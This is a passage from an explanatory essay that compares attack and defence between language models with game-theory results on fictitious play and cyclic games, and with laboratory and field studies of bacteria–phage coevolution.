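A much older way to damp cycles is fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. Each player chooses the best response to the average of all the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games.

The two-attack game shows why this works. If the attacker has used A in 60% of all past rounds, the defender guards A, even if the last ten attacks were all B. Old attacks count as much as recent ones, so after 1,000 rounds a new attack shifts the average by at most a tenth of a percentage point. If X and Y are the attacker's and defender's average shares over the whole history, the attacker could gain |1 − 2Y| by choosing the best response to the defender's average, and the defender could gain |1 − 2X| by doing the same against the attacker's. In continuous play,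 the sum of these gains is proportional to 1/t, so it halves whenever the length of the history, t, doubles. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), Harris established this rate for continuous fictitious play in 1998.

Play in separate rounds overshoots and converges more slowly. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap after t rounds falls as 1/√t in every zero-sum game, so halving it would take four times as many rounds. That holds for simple cases such as the two-attack game, given a fixed rule for breaking ties. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) refutes the general conjecture with a game of ten strategies per player in which the gap shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game with (k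 + 1)² − 5 strategies in which the gap falls only as t^(−1/k). With 76 strategies (k = 8), halving the gap takes about 256 times as many rounds. These games were built as worst cases, but language models have far more than 76 ways to attack.

In fictitious play, only the players' average strategies converge. The newest defender still specialises in stopping whichever attack has been more common so far. To benefit from the convergence, a developer would have to deploy a random mixture of saved defenders, or train one model to behave like that mixture.

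### Ladders and cycles

How much damping a contest needs depends on how much general strength decides the result. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that any zero-sum game in which both players have the same options splits into two parts. In the first, each player has a rating, which is its average result against everyone, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the result. The second part is cyclic and consists of whatever the ratings don't explain. It resembles rock-paper-scissors, with each player's wins and losses cancelling out.

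Attackers and defenders have different options, as do hosts and parasites, and Balduzzi and colleagues left such contests out of their theory for that reason. The standard solution is to let each player take both roles, as Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) did for games like chess in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. The attacker and defender saved in the same round can form a team that plays both roles. Team A's lead over team B is the success rate of A's attacker against B's defender, minus the success rate of B's attacker against A's defender.

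Applied to the three invented time-shift grids, and to a chase in which both far corners are 30%, this gives the following, in percentage points:

| Contest | Team 2's lead over 1 | Team 3's lead over 2 | Team 3's lead over 1 | Ratings of teams 1, 2, 3 | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 40 | 40 | 80 | −40, 0, +40 | none |
| Cycling | 40 | 40 | −40 | 0, 0, 0 | 40 |
| Stable balance | 40 | 0 | 40 | −27, +13, +13 | none |
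| Chase | 40 | 40 | 0 | −13, 0, +13 | 27 |

Escalation consists entirely of the ladder part, and cycling entirely of the rock-paper-scissors part. In the chase, where each team beats only its predecessor, the ladder part comes only from the ends of the record, because the first team has no predecessor to beat and the last has no successor to lose to. If a chase lasted ten rounds and each win was by 40 points, the first team would be rated −4, the last +4 and all the others zero. Pairing the models makes it impossible to tell which side improved, so a ladder can also mean that only the defender got better.

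Plain self-play against the latest opponent works when strategies can be ranked from weakest to strongest, because whatever beats the newest version also beats the older ones. Where strategies beat one another in a cycle, self-play circles through them. Balduzzi and colleagues compared training methods on Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide ten coins among three areas and the higher bid wins each area. Methods that trained against a mixture of all earlier players greatly outperformed self-play's final player. But when all the players from self-play were judged as a group, self-play slightly outperformed two of the three other methods, so the discarded versions contained much of what it had seemed to lack.

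Czarnecki and colleagues studied the balance of ladder and cycle in nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 computer players of varying strength and matched them against each other. Cycles were most extensive at middling strength and shrank towards the best players, giving the results the shape of a spinning top. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

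They then simulated learning with a limited memory. Each population began with the weakest players, and at each step a new player that beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, which differed between games, training almost always reached the strongest players. A pure ladder needed a population of only one, while no size was enough for a purely cyclic game. If attack and defence among language models had the spinning-top shape, an archive of moderate size would be enough for training to progress instead of cycling, and cycles would fade as models improved.

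There is reason to doubt that attack and defence among AI models have this shape. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that people choose to play games in which practice pays off, so games that survive as pastimes are a biased sample. Colonel Blotto, a game devised by theorists, had the opposite shape, with more strategies needed at higher levels of play. Its players spread limited resources over several fronts while staying unpredictable, much like a defender facing many kinds of attack. Researchers can also count cycles directly in Core War, a contest in which small programs try to disable one another in a shared memory.

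### When a robust defence exists but training misses it

The most extreme form of learning is to play the best response to the opponent's latest move. In the two-attack game, players who do this never settle. The attacker uses A, the defender guards A, the attacker switches to B, the defender guards B, and the attacker returns to A. No fixed choice is safe in that game, but Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, found the same behaviour in a game where a fixed, robust defence exists.

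Their defender is a linear classifier, which sorts items into two classes by a weighted sum of their features. The attacker can shift each feature by up to a fixed amount. In one experiment, a single strong feature indicates the right class 70% of the time, and the attacker's shifts are too small to reverse it. About 2,000 other features are weak only in that the attacker can reverse them. Each averages 0.01 in the positive class, and the attacker can shift it by 0.02. On unaltered data, each is right about 84% of the time, and together they identify the class almost perfectly.

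If the classifier gives a weak feature positive weight, the attacker moves the feature's average from 0.01 to −0.01. A classifier trained on the altered data therefore gives the feature negative weight. The attacker then shifts the average in the original data up from 0.01 to 0.03, and retraining makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved that these reversals continue indefinitely if there are enough weak features and training penalises large weights strongly enough.

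Yet the game has an equilibrium in which the classifier ignores the weak features, and every equilibrium has the same classifier. The equilibrium attack is milder than the strongest one and shifts the weak features just far enough to make them uninformative, which leaves the defender no pattern to learn. The strongest attack is less effective at training the defender to ignore these features, because it reverses the pattern and the defender keeps learning the reversed version.

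In the experiment, the alternately trained classifier labelled every item correctly when unaltered but none correctly under attack. Another classifier was trained against a formula for how the attacker would respond to its weights. It scored 70% both with and without an attack, the best that the strong feature allows. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 20% with the alternating method and about 80% with the anticipating method.

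The robust classifier loses 30 points of ordinary accuracy in exchange for generality, which is the same kind of loss that c represents. The alternating method fails to find this classifier because each round trains against the previous attack. The remedy does not carry over directly to deep networks, because there is no exact formula for the best attack on them. OpenAI's practice of retraining on newly found injections is closer to the alternating method, although a developer that also keeps old attacks in the training data moves towards fictitious play.

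### Assumptions that fail for language models

The theorems assume that players either find the best response or know how well every option would do, including those they haven't tried. A language model learns from the attempts it happens to make, and its training can get stuck. Approximate responses sometimes help. When Balcan and colleagues let the classifier take only one small training step per round, the alternating method was about as robust as the anticipating one. A second step reduced its robustness by about 10 points and a third by almost 20. Incomplete learning can therefore damp a cycle, but it also weakens guarantees about reaching equilibrium. Self-RedTeam, which trains an attacking and a defending language model together, offers a safety guarantee that applies if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, but nothing in the cycling theorems suggests that ordinary self-play will reach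 one.

**Zero-sum payoffs.** The game is not strictly zero-sum, because a developer loses when its model refuses harmless requests and attackers gain nothing from that. It still behaves like a zero-sum game, because a loss that depends only on a player's own choice, such as c, leaves the other side's preferences unchanged. The results break down when attacks matter differently to the two sides. A scam might earn its author a few dollars and cost the developer a major customer, while another attack might earn its author more and do the developer little harm. Outside zero-sum games, even the averages of fictitious play do not always converge.

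In a game with a fixed, finite list of strategies, escalation always ends because the players eventually run out of stronger strategies. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) points out that contests between trained models are often open-ended, because the number of possible strategies may be infinite.

A single new attack can change the outcome of the two-attack game. Suppose the defender has settled on the complete defence, so that no attack succeeds. Someone then invents attack C, which gets past it, and the defender learns a separate guard that stops only C. If c is below two-thirds, the defender now circles between the complete defence and the guard against C, while the attacker circles between the old attacks and the new one. On average, half of all attacks succeed again, until the defender finds a defence against all three that is worth using. The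 long-run outcome then depends on how quickly each side invents new options, which a fixed table of payoffs does not include.

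## Bacteria and phage over hundreds of generations: escalation that slows

Bacteria and phage evolve new defences and attacks by mutation, and they multiply so quickly that biologists can follow hundreds of generations within a few months. The most thoroughly studied pair is a strain of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, originally from a sugar beet leaf, and a phage called phi-2. In rich broth the two escalate for about 250 bacterial generations, and then the escalation slows. The usual explanation is that bacteria that resist more types of phage, and phage that infect more types of bacteria, tend to reproduce less well. The evidence for this is stronger for the bacteria than for the phage.

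### How phage get in and how bacteria keep them out

*Using Microbial Microcosms to Study Host–parasite Coevolution* (Brockhurst, 2010) compares the typical phage to a lunar lander. The phage has a head containing its genome, a cylindrical tail, and legs called tail fibres. The fibres attach to receptors, which are particular molecules on the surface of a bacterium. The tail then contracts and injects the genome, the cell's machinery copies the phage, and the copies burst out, killing the cell.

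Bacteria have several defences, including enzymes that cut up phage DNA inside the cell, but the resistance in these experiments comes mainly from changes at the cell surface. A mutation alters or removes the receptor that the phage attaches to, which keeps the phage out. The phage can get back in if its attachment proteins mutate to fit the altered receptor or a different one. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova, 2025) describes an example in *E. coli* and the phage lambda. The bacterium largely stops making LamB, the surface protein that lambda attaches to. Lambda then acquires mutations that let it attach to another protein, OmpF. Further mutations in the bacterium change OmpF or an inner protein complex that carries lambda's DNA into the cell.

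A bacterium can lose a receptor more easily than a phage can evolve to bind a new one, because many mutations can spoil a molecule and few produce a good fit. Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin argued in the 1980s that this asymmetry limits coevolution. Dennehy reports their estimate that, in a small culture vessel, a phage mutant able to infect resistant bacteria would arise at a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in seven years. Koskella and Brockhurst (2014), in *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, count only half a cycle to one and a half cycles in the early experiments with *E. coli*, where a full cycle is a new resistance followed by a phage that overcomes it. Each experiment ended with a bacterium that the phage could not infect.

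Bacteria and phage can also survive freezing and do not evolve while frozen, which makes the time-shift test possible. Lopez Pascua and colleagues, for instance, used samples stored at −80 °C after every second transfer.

### Twelve cultures and 400 generations

Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey reported the classic experiment in *Antagonistic coevolution between a bacterium and a bacteriophage* (2002). They started 12 replicate cultures from genetically identical bacteria and genetically identical phage, and moved a sample of each culture into fresh broth 50 times, over about 400 bacterial generations. Resistance and infectivity rose in all 12 cultures. Later bacteria resisted a wider range of phage, and later phage infected a wider range of bacteria.

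Bacteria that resisted the phage of their own time also resisted the ancestral phage. By itself, this is only weak evidence of escalation. The ancestral phage had never adapted to an altered receptor, so many alterations might have stopped it, even in bacteria that were only swapping one specialised resistance for another. The widening ranges are better evidence, because such swaps would not have widened them.

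However, the assay Buckling and Rainey used to measure infectivity, which later studies of the same bacterium and phage adopted, cannot distinguish one phage that infects many hosts from a mix of specialists. The experimenter draws a line of phage across a plate, streaks bacterial colonies across it, and counts a colony as susceptible if the phage inhibit its growth at all. Because the line contains a whole phage population, ten specialists that each infect a different tenth of the colonies would get the same score as one phage that infects them all. Scanlan and colleagues (2011), in *Genetic basis of infectivity evolution in a bacteriophage*, largely resolved this ambiguity by examining individual phage from a coevolving population. These phage also infected more hosts over time, and bacteria became more resistant to individual phage.

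Time-shift tests on the same bacterium and phage also point to escalation. Over several weeks, Brockhurst and others tested bacteria from each time step against phage from the same step, two steps earlier and two steps later. In nearly all cases, later phage infected more bacteria, earlier phage infected fewer, and later bacteria were more resistant. Gandon and colleagues warned that tests over such short shifts cannot distinguish escalation from the rising part of a cycle, so Buckling and Rainey's longer record is stronger evidence.

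The 12 cultures escalated in partly different ways. Of the variation that Buckling and Rainey's statistical model explained, 62% came from parallel change, which the cultures shared, and 38% from divergent change, which differed between them. The cultures had the same ancestors and conditions, so the differences must have begun with chance, such as which mutation happened to arise first. Bacteria also resisted phage from their own culture better than phage from other cultures, so part of their apparently general resistance was specific to the phage they had evolved with.

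Buckling and Rainey did not expect the rise to go on indefinitely. They warned that directional change of this kind must eventually meet limits.

### Phage evolution with and without a changing host

A phage population in a test tube would evolve even if its host did not, because it also adapts to the broth, the temperature and the transfers. To separate these changes from those caused by the host's evolution, Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues (2010), in *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates*, set up 12 cultures, each with 10 million identical bacteria and 10,000 identical phage. In six of them, they moved 1% of the whole culture to fresh broth every two days, so both sides could evolve. In the other six, they killed the bacteria with chloroform at each transfer and gave the surviving phage 10 million fresh cells of the original strain. After 12 transfers, they sequenced the phage genomes.

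| Phage after 12 transfers | Bacteria evolved too | Bacteria stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic distance from the ancestral phage | 22.7 | 11.1 |
| Average number of mutated sites | 52.8 | 37.5 |
| Share of genetic variation that lay between cultures | 45% | 6% |

Genetic distance here reflects both the number of mutations and how common each had become. It was twice as large where the bacteria could evolve. Four genes account for 9.6 of the 11.6 points of difference, and all four probably help the phage attach to its host. The rest of the genome changed by similar amounts in both groups, and phage numbers were also similar. Paterson and colleagues therefore rejected the idea that the coevolving phage populations had been smaller and so more subject to chance changes.

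Phage that had evolved against unchanging bacteria improved in much the same way in each culture and ended up closely resembling one another. They infected none of the bacteria from the coevolving cultures, where the bacteria had also evolved.

These results show that the bacteria's changes caused much of the phage's, but not that the phage were escalating, because genes change quickly in both a race and a cycle. Tail fibres became shorter in both groups of phage. In the coevolving phage, larger deletions in the tail-fibre gene were associated with a wider range of hosts, but in the other group the range did not widen. Paterson and colleagues also found several versions of the attachment genes within single cultures. They could not tell whether new versions were still replacing old ones, as in a race, or selection was keeping several versions in circulation.

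### When the race slows

Twelve transfers are only about 100 bacterial generations at the rate of Buckling and Rainey's cultures. Hall and colleagues (2011) studied the same pair for much longer in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, over sixty rounds of transfer according to Jdeed and colleagues. Hall's team combined infection tests with sequences of the phage's tail-fibre gene.

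According to Koskella and Brockhurst's summary of the results, new resistance mutations and new infectivity mutations took over their populations in turn for the first 200 to 250 generations. Bacteria came to resist a wider range of phage, and phage came to infect a wider range of bacteria. After that, the response to selection weakened and both ranges levelled off. At eight generations per transfer, this change came around the 25th to 31st transfer. An experiment of 12 transfers ends less than halfway to that point, which is probably why short studies of this pair find arms races. The slowdown is consistent with Buckling and Rainey's result, because a range that widens for 250 generations and then stays flat still ends much wider than it started.

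The contest continued after the ranges levelled off, because specialisms went on cycling. Hall and colleagues found fluctuating selection throughout the experiment, and it became more important as the arms race slowed. The two processes ran together and the balance between them shifted, although the paper's title suggests a switch from one to the other.

Averages for whole populations would have missed this. If a bacterial population resists half of the phage it meets, each bacterium might resist half of them, with the half varying between bacteria, or half of the bacteria might resist all the phage and the rest none. The average is the same in both cases, and it can stay the same while one type replaces another. Lopez Pascua and colleagues therefore insist on testing individual clones, and in their experiments they tested 120 bacteria against 120 phage from each culture, or 14,400 pairings.

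The curve might also be flat because the race continued very slowly. If a mutant grows faster than its rivals by a fraction s per generation, the ratio of its numbers to theirs multiplies by about e^s each generation. Starting as one cell among 100 million, it needs ln(10⁸)/s generations to make up half of the population. That is about 37 generations if its advantage is 50%, but about 370 if the advantage is 5%, which is longer than the part of the experiment that remained after the slowdown. If a new resistance had drawbacks that cancelled most of its benefit, the race would therefore appear to stop well before it did.

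### Do rising costs explain the slowdown?

Hall and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of fitness that grows as bacteria resist more types of phage and phage infect more types of bacteria. The mechanism is fairly clear in the bacteria. Resistance mutations in *P. fluorescens* alter its lipopolysaccharides, large molecules on the cell surface that phage attach to but that also have other functions for the bacterium. As these molecules work less well, the bacterium becomes less fit. At some point, a further alteration reduces fitness more than the extra protection increases it.

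The best argument for this explanation is that the broadest types existed in some populations but did not take over. Dennehy notes that average resistance and infectivity levelled off at intermediate values, although some populations contained bacteria that resisted every phage and phage that infected every bacterium. Mutation had evidently produced these types, and selection should have made them common if breadth carried no disadvantage. However, they could only have been tested against a sample of opponents, and a phage that infects all sampled bacteria may still fail against the next mutant. Finding such types in some populations also doesn't show that mutation could produce them in the others.

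A second piece of evidence is weaker because it is only a correlation. Lopez Pascua and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the long experiment, write that the increase in fluctuating selection "correlates with" a growing loss of fitness in bacteria that resist a wide range of phage. Many other things increase during a long experiment, including the variety of types in each culture and the number of harmful mutations unrelated to resistance, and any of them would correlate with a change over the same period.

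A serious rival explanation for the phage is that they ran out of useful mutations. Phage need several mutations to infect a broad range of hosts, whereas bacteria can gain broad resistance from a single mutation and so are unlikely to have run out. Hall, Scanlan and Buckling (2011), in *Bacteria-phage coevolution and the emergence of generalist pathogens*, concluded that generalist phage are more likely to emerge through long coevolution than by adapting to one new host.

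Rough arithmetic shows why. Paterson and colleagues' cultures held about 150 million phage each. Jdeed and colleagues give mutation rates of up to 8 × 10⁻⁷ per nucleotide per replication for some DNA phage. At that rate, any one position in the genome mutates in about 120 phage each time the population replicates, but two specific positions mutate together in the same phage only about once every 10,000 times the population replicates. Phage can therefore accumulate several mutations only if each is useful when it arises. Early in the race, bacteria with slightly better resistance made such single mutations useful. If the next useful change required two mutations at once, the phage would stall even if infecting a broader range of bacteria did not reduce their fitness.

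Koskella and Brockhurst call the costs to phage "poorly characterized", though generalist phage do seem to grow more slowly. Bacterial costs alone would probably not make both sides level off partway, as they did here. In the simple gene-for-gene model, if resistance has a cost and a broad host range has none, broad parasites take over and hosts then lose their resistance. Something was therefore holding the phage back too, either a cost or a shortage of suitable mutations. Costs are a good explanation of why the bacteria slowed, but whether they also slowed the phage is an open question. A firmer test would be to change the cost of resistance, leave mutation and population size alone, and check whether the slowdown came earlier or later.

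### How far one pair in rich broth can be generalised

The phi-2 experiments show that escalation can go on for hundreds of generations without new material from outside, since every variant descended from one bacterium and one phage. They also show that an asymmetry in mutation does not necessarily let the bacteria win quickly. They are much weaker evidence of how often other pairs would behave the same way. Koskella and Brockhurst list similar races in a disease-causing strain of *E. coli*, the marine bacterium *Cellulophaga baltica* and the cyanobacterium *Synechococcus*, each with its own phage. But phi-2 became the standard subject partly because it lasts, since a phage that dies out after one round is of little use for studying long coevolution.

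The early *E. coli* arms races may have been short because of the organisms' history. The strain had lived in laboratories for decades and had defects in its lipopolysaccharides, and its phage had specialised on it for many generations. Lambda and the same strain had a long arms race only after lambda gained the ability to use OmpF, a receptor new to it. Koskella and Brockhurst suggest that long arms races may be common when a phage is new to a bacterium or to a receptor. If so, the first 250 generations with phi-2 show how coevolution begins, but are a poor guide to how it proceeds between a phage and a bacterium with a long shared history.

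Rich broth probably favours escalation as well, because resistance is less of a handicap when food is plentiful. The broth can even hide the handicap completely. Dennehy gives the example of *Pseudomonas phaseolicola*, which becomes resistant to one phage by losing the hair-like pili on its surface. This has no measurable drawback in the laboratory, but on a plant the bacterium uses its pili to hold on to leaves. The number of phage genotypes also matters. In *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022) halted the race between *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and phi-2 by using two genotypes of the phage together instead of one.

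Bacteria also have defences other than resistance through receptors. One is CRISPR, an immune system that stores short pieces of phage DNA and uses them to recognise the phage later. The stored piece has to match the attacker, so a small mutation can be enough for the phage to escape, and the advantage in mutation shifts from the bacteria to the phage.

Even for this one pair, a few hundred generations may be too short to show the final outcome. Jdeed and colleagues point out that cycling can divide a population into separate groups of bacteria and phage, and that a new arms race can then start within each group. Range might also fall again, as it does in the slow cycle of Sasaki's model. If an experiment ended near the top of such a cycle, its results would look like a plateau.

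## What moves bacteria and phage between escalation, cycling and extinction

The bacterium and phage that escalate for about 250 generations in rich broth often cycle in poor broth or in soil. Many other pairs hardly coevolve, because the phage dies out or the bacteria become permanently resistant. To find out why, biologists have changed one condition at a time, such as the food supply or how thoroughly they mix the culture. Most results fit the idea that bacteria keep widening their resistance when they encounter phage often and resistance reduces their fitness only slightly.

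### Nutrients in broth

Lopez Pascua and colleagues grew *Pseudomonas fluorescens* with the phage phi-2 for 12 transfers, with six populations in a rich medium and six in one with a tenth of the nutrients. They tested 14,400 pairings per population across six dates to follow each side's range through time. Five of the six populations in the rich medium escalated, but only two of the six in the poor medium did. In three of the other four, the ranges on both sides changed markedly but in no consistent direction, which is cycling in range. Broad types evolved readily there, but narrower ones often replaced them.

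On average, ranges varied as much over time in poor medium as in rich medium. Nutrients affected the direction of change more than its amount. In both media, changes of specialism accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the statistical analysis explained.

Five of the seven escalating populations were in one medium and two in the other, which by itself is weak evidence that nutrients matter. If nutrients made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. Thousands of pairings make the classification of each population more reliable, but there are still only 12 populations. A separate experiment supports the result. *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps* (Harrison, Laine and colleagues, 2013) found that the same bacterium and phage evolved faster, and reached broader ranges, in full-strength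 broth than in broth diluted to a tenth of that strength.

Nutrients could have this effect by making resistance less of a handicap or by making populations denser, so that bacteria and phage meet more often. In the range model, either change is enough. Measurements by Harrison and colleagues suggest that the smaller handicap mattered more in broth. Bacteria were about twice as dense in the full-strength broth, but phage were no denser. A bacterium's risk of infection depends on how many phage surround it, so that risk probably changed little. But without phage, resistant bacteria competed less well in the weak broth than in the full-strength broth.

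### Mixing, and nutrients in soil

Mixing is a more direct way to change how often bacteria meet phage. In *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015) put *P. fluorescens* and phi-2 in compost. They left some populations undisturbed, stirred others once a day, and grew a third set in soil and water that they shook continuously. They tested bacteria and phage from day 9 against opponents from earlier, the same day and day 14.

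In the shaken cultures, later bacteria resisted more phage and later phage infected more bacteria, so both sides escalated. In the undisturbed and stirred soil, bacteria resisted phage from their own time better than earlier or later phage, which fits a cycle between bacteria specialised against different phage. Only the bacteria provide evidence of cycling, because phage infectivity didn't change significantly in either soil treatment. Three dates over two weeks are also too few to show an old type returning.

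Shaking changed more than how often bacteria met phage. For example, the shaken cultures received fresh soil and water about every five days, which renewed their nutrients. To test whether nutrients explained the result, Gómez and colleagues added rich broth to some soil populations and plain water to others, and both groups cycled. The team also simulated phage spreading among bacteria on a grid. Mixing moved the bacteria from cycling towards escalation when infection was unlikely at each encounter, but they escalated with or without mixing when infection was likely. In the simulation, mixing mattered because it exposed bacteria to more phage.

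Extra nutrients therefore promoted escalation in broth but not in soil, probably because they affected the phage differently. In soil, the added broth increased the number of bacteria but reduced the number of phage, so each bacterium's risk of infection probably fell. Shaking increased the numbers of both bacteria and phage. Gómez and colleagues inferred the change in encounters from these densities rather than measuring it.

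Resistance also reduces fitness far more in soil than in broth. Koskella and Brockhurst report that bacteria which evolved resistance in soil were 36% less fit, whereas bacteria which evolved it in broth were no less fit than their ancestor. If resistance reduces fitness by a fraction c, and phage kill a susceptible bacterium with probability p before it can divide, then even resistance that stops every phage is beneficial only when p is greater than c. With a 36% reduction, phage would have to kill more than 36% of susceptible bacteria in each generation for resistance to be beneficial.

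Shaking raises p, and food lowers c. In soil, food probably lowered both p and c. Average resistance rose when Gómez and colleagues added nutrients, which suggests that resistance reduced the bacteria's fitness by less than before. That change was evidently too small to start an arms race.

Resisting one phage can harm a bacterium more than resisting another. Jdeed and colleagues describe an experiment with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and six phages, some of which attach to the bacterium's pili and others to its lipopolysaccharides. Bacteria can resist the phages that use pili by growing fewer pili, but they then swim less well. These phages cycled with the bacteria, while the others escalated. This fits the idea that resistance leads to cycling when it harms the bacterium, although the six phages will also differ in other ways that could explain the result.

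### Changing food supplies and migration

Harrison and colleagues also tested the effect of a changing food supply. They switched cultures between full-strength and tenth-strength broth every one, two or four transfers, and kept others in broth of constant, average strength. The experiment lasted 16 transfers, or about 120 bacterial generations. Under the fastest switching, resistance evolved more slowly than in constant broth, and bacteria ended up resistant to the narrowest range of phage. Under the slowest switching, resistance evolved faster than in constant broth, but phage still ended up able to infect a narrower range of bacteria.

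The team suspected that fast switching interrupts new mutations before they can take over. To measure how long a takeover takes, they mixed ordinary bacteria with an equal number of marked bacteria whose colonies turn blue. If either type reaches 99% of the population, a useful mutation has probably arisen in a cell of that type and spread through its descendants. In full-strength broth with phage, one type reached 99% after 3.5 transfers on average, or about 26 generations. In tenth-strength broth, neither type reached 99% within ten transfers.

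A rich spell of four transfers is therefore just long enough for a resistance mutation to take over, but a spell of one transfer is too short, and the poor spell that follows favours susceptible bacteria again. This explains the slower race the experiment found. The experiment did not find cycling, and the differences in how broad resistance became were only borderline statistically significant.

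According to Koskella and Brockhurst, when bacteria and phage can move between populations, the fastest-coevolving population determines how fast the others coevolve. Migration of less than about 1% per generation can speed up an arms race by bringing in useful variants. Above about 10%, the populations become so similar that migrants bring few new variants, and the arms race is no faster than in isolation. When conditions vary over time rather than from place to place, the whole population goes through the poor periods, so no rich population elsewhere can preserve resistant types.

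### More than one phage

Most of these experiments started with a single phage genotype. In their 2022 experiment, Castledine and colleagues grew *P. fluorescens* with either of two phi-2 genotypes, P1 and P2, or with both, keeping the total volume of phage suspension the same. Although the genotypes differed by only eight mutations, bacteria that had become resistant to P2 remained susceptible to P1, and only about half of those resistant to P1 also resisted P2.

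Over 12 days, bacteria and phage escalated when only one of the two phage genotypes was present. With both present, the phage continued to improve, but the bacteria gained no further resistance after day 4. Castledine and colleagues suggest that few mutations stop both genotypes, or that a surface change large enough to do so would harm the bacteria too much, but they did not test these explanations.

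Averaged over the three sampling dates, 91% of the bacteria in the mixed cultures still resisted phage from the same date, slightly more than in the cultures with one genotype. The phage had started with a very low success rate, and the experiment ended too soon to show how much it could rise.

Castledine, Szczutkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Short-term antagonism between bacteriophages and macrophages decreases with bacteria-phage coevolution*, found a similar one-sided pattern in *P. aeruginosa*. They used two phages, 14-1 and PNM, which come from a treatment for human infections and attach to different receptors. Over six days the phage mixture became more infective, while the share of resistant bacteria stayed at roughly 30%.

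When the team added macrophages, immune cells that engulf microbes, the share of resistant bacteria rose from 29% to 58% and the phage did not improve. The phage PNM was present in four of six cultures without macrophages but in only one of six with them, so the macrophages may have left most bacterial populations with only one phage to resist. This is weaker evidence about diversity than the 2022 experiment, because the team added fresh phage every day and had no single-phage cultures for comparison.

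### Bacteria and phage on horse chestnut leaves

In nature, bacteria and phage mix unevenly, food varies, and many kinds of phage are present, all of which should work against a long arms race. *Long-term genomic coevolution of host-parasite interaction in the natural environment* notes that laboratory arms races differ substantially from what happens in nature. Some of the best field evidence comes from the leaves of horse chestnut trees in Britain, where researchers have run time-shift tests, pairing bacteria and phage from different months.

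Koskella and Brockhurst describe one such test, in which bacteria were most resistant to phage from the month before and least resistant to phage from the month after. Over such short time shifts, either escalation or cycling could produce this pattern. Jdeed and colleagues report a longer comparison that used monthly phage samples from eight trees over six months. Phage were better at infecting bacteria from their own time or the recent past than bacteria from further back. They had apparently lost some ability to infect older bacteria, which suggests cycling or a chase.

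One season is too short to show whether old types return. The bacteria on a leaf are also a community, not the descendants of one cell, and wind, rain and insects can bring in new strains, so resistance may have changed because different bacteria arrived, without any of them evolving. The environment also matters. Penczykowski and colleagues report that the share of bacteria susceptible to phage ranged from under 10% to nearly 40% between trees, and that the average peaked at 35% in July.

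Results from other natural systems are mixed. Koskella and Brockhurst cite a study in which the five main genotypes of a phage that infects cyanobacteria rose and fell both within a day and over five years. They also cite an arms race between phytoplankton and viruses during an algal bloom in large enclosures that imitate natural conditions.

### When the phage lose

A contest can also end before it escalates or cycles. In the early *E. coli* experiments, it ended after between half a round and one and a half rounds, once the bacteria had evolved resistance that the phage could not overcome. Lenski and Levin attributed this to the phage's difficulty in adapting to a changed receptor.

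The *E. coli* strain's long history in laboratories may have shortened these contests, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Koskella and Brockhurst list similarly limited coevolution in cyanobacteria, the cholera bacterium and various marine bacteria.

Biologists usually study pairs that they already know will coevolve, which makes long contests look more common than they are. In *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community*, Castledine, Padfield and colleagues (2025) instead used three species of soil bacteria that can live together, each with a phage that infects only that species. They grew each pair alone and all three pairs together for eight weeks, with six replicates of each. Two of the three phages died out within two to four weeks, whether or not the other species were present.

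The two extinctions had different causes. The *Variovorax* phage disappeared after its host became resistant. By week 2, all the *Variovorax* bacteria tested from the separate cultures were resistant, as were 90% of those from the community. The *Pseudomonas* phage disappeared even though only 7% of its hosts were resistant in the separate cultures and none in the community. That phage was probably poorly suited to its host strain from the start. Each weekly transfer removed 99% of the culture, so a phage that multiplied too slowly would vanish even without resistance.

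Only *Ochrobactrum* and its phage coexisted for the full eight weeks. In separate cultures, about half of the bacteria resisted the original phage by week 2, and the phage then slowly became more infective. The bacteria did not respond with a lasting increase in resistance, so Castledine and colleagues call the coevolution limited and asymmetrical. In the community, they found no resistant bacteria at week 2 and only 4% resistant at week 6. The phage there became too scarce to detect in five of six cultures at week 6, though it had not died out.

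Resistance did not measurably reduce the fitness of *Ochrobactrum* or *Variovorax*, even when they competed with the other species. A loss of fitness therefore doesn't explain why resistance was rarer in the community. More likely, the bacteria met phage less often or produced fewer mutations, since competition kept their numbers down. Without such a loss, *Variovorax* also had nothing to gain from becoming susceptible again once its phage had gone.

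These results show that a contest can end because the attacker fails, even if the defender doesn't improve. But they come from only three pairs in one very dilute medium, so we can't tell from them how often phage lose in general.

### CRISPR, an inherited memory of past phage

In all these cases, bacteria depended on random mutations for resistance. With CRISPR, a bacterium instead copies a piece of the attacking phage's DNA, called a spacer and about 30 letters long, into a particular region of its own genome. The cell makes RNA from the spacer, and proteins called Cas use the RNA to find matching DNA and cut it. The bacterium's descendants inherit the spacer, so they are immune to that phage even if they have never encountered it.

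The phage can escape by changing a single letter in the matching stretch of DNA, or by changing a short sequence beside it that the bacterium uses to distinguish phage DNA from its own stored copy. After either change, the stored copy no longer protects the bacterium, which then needs a new spacer.

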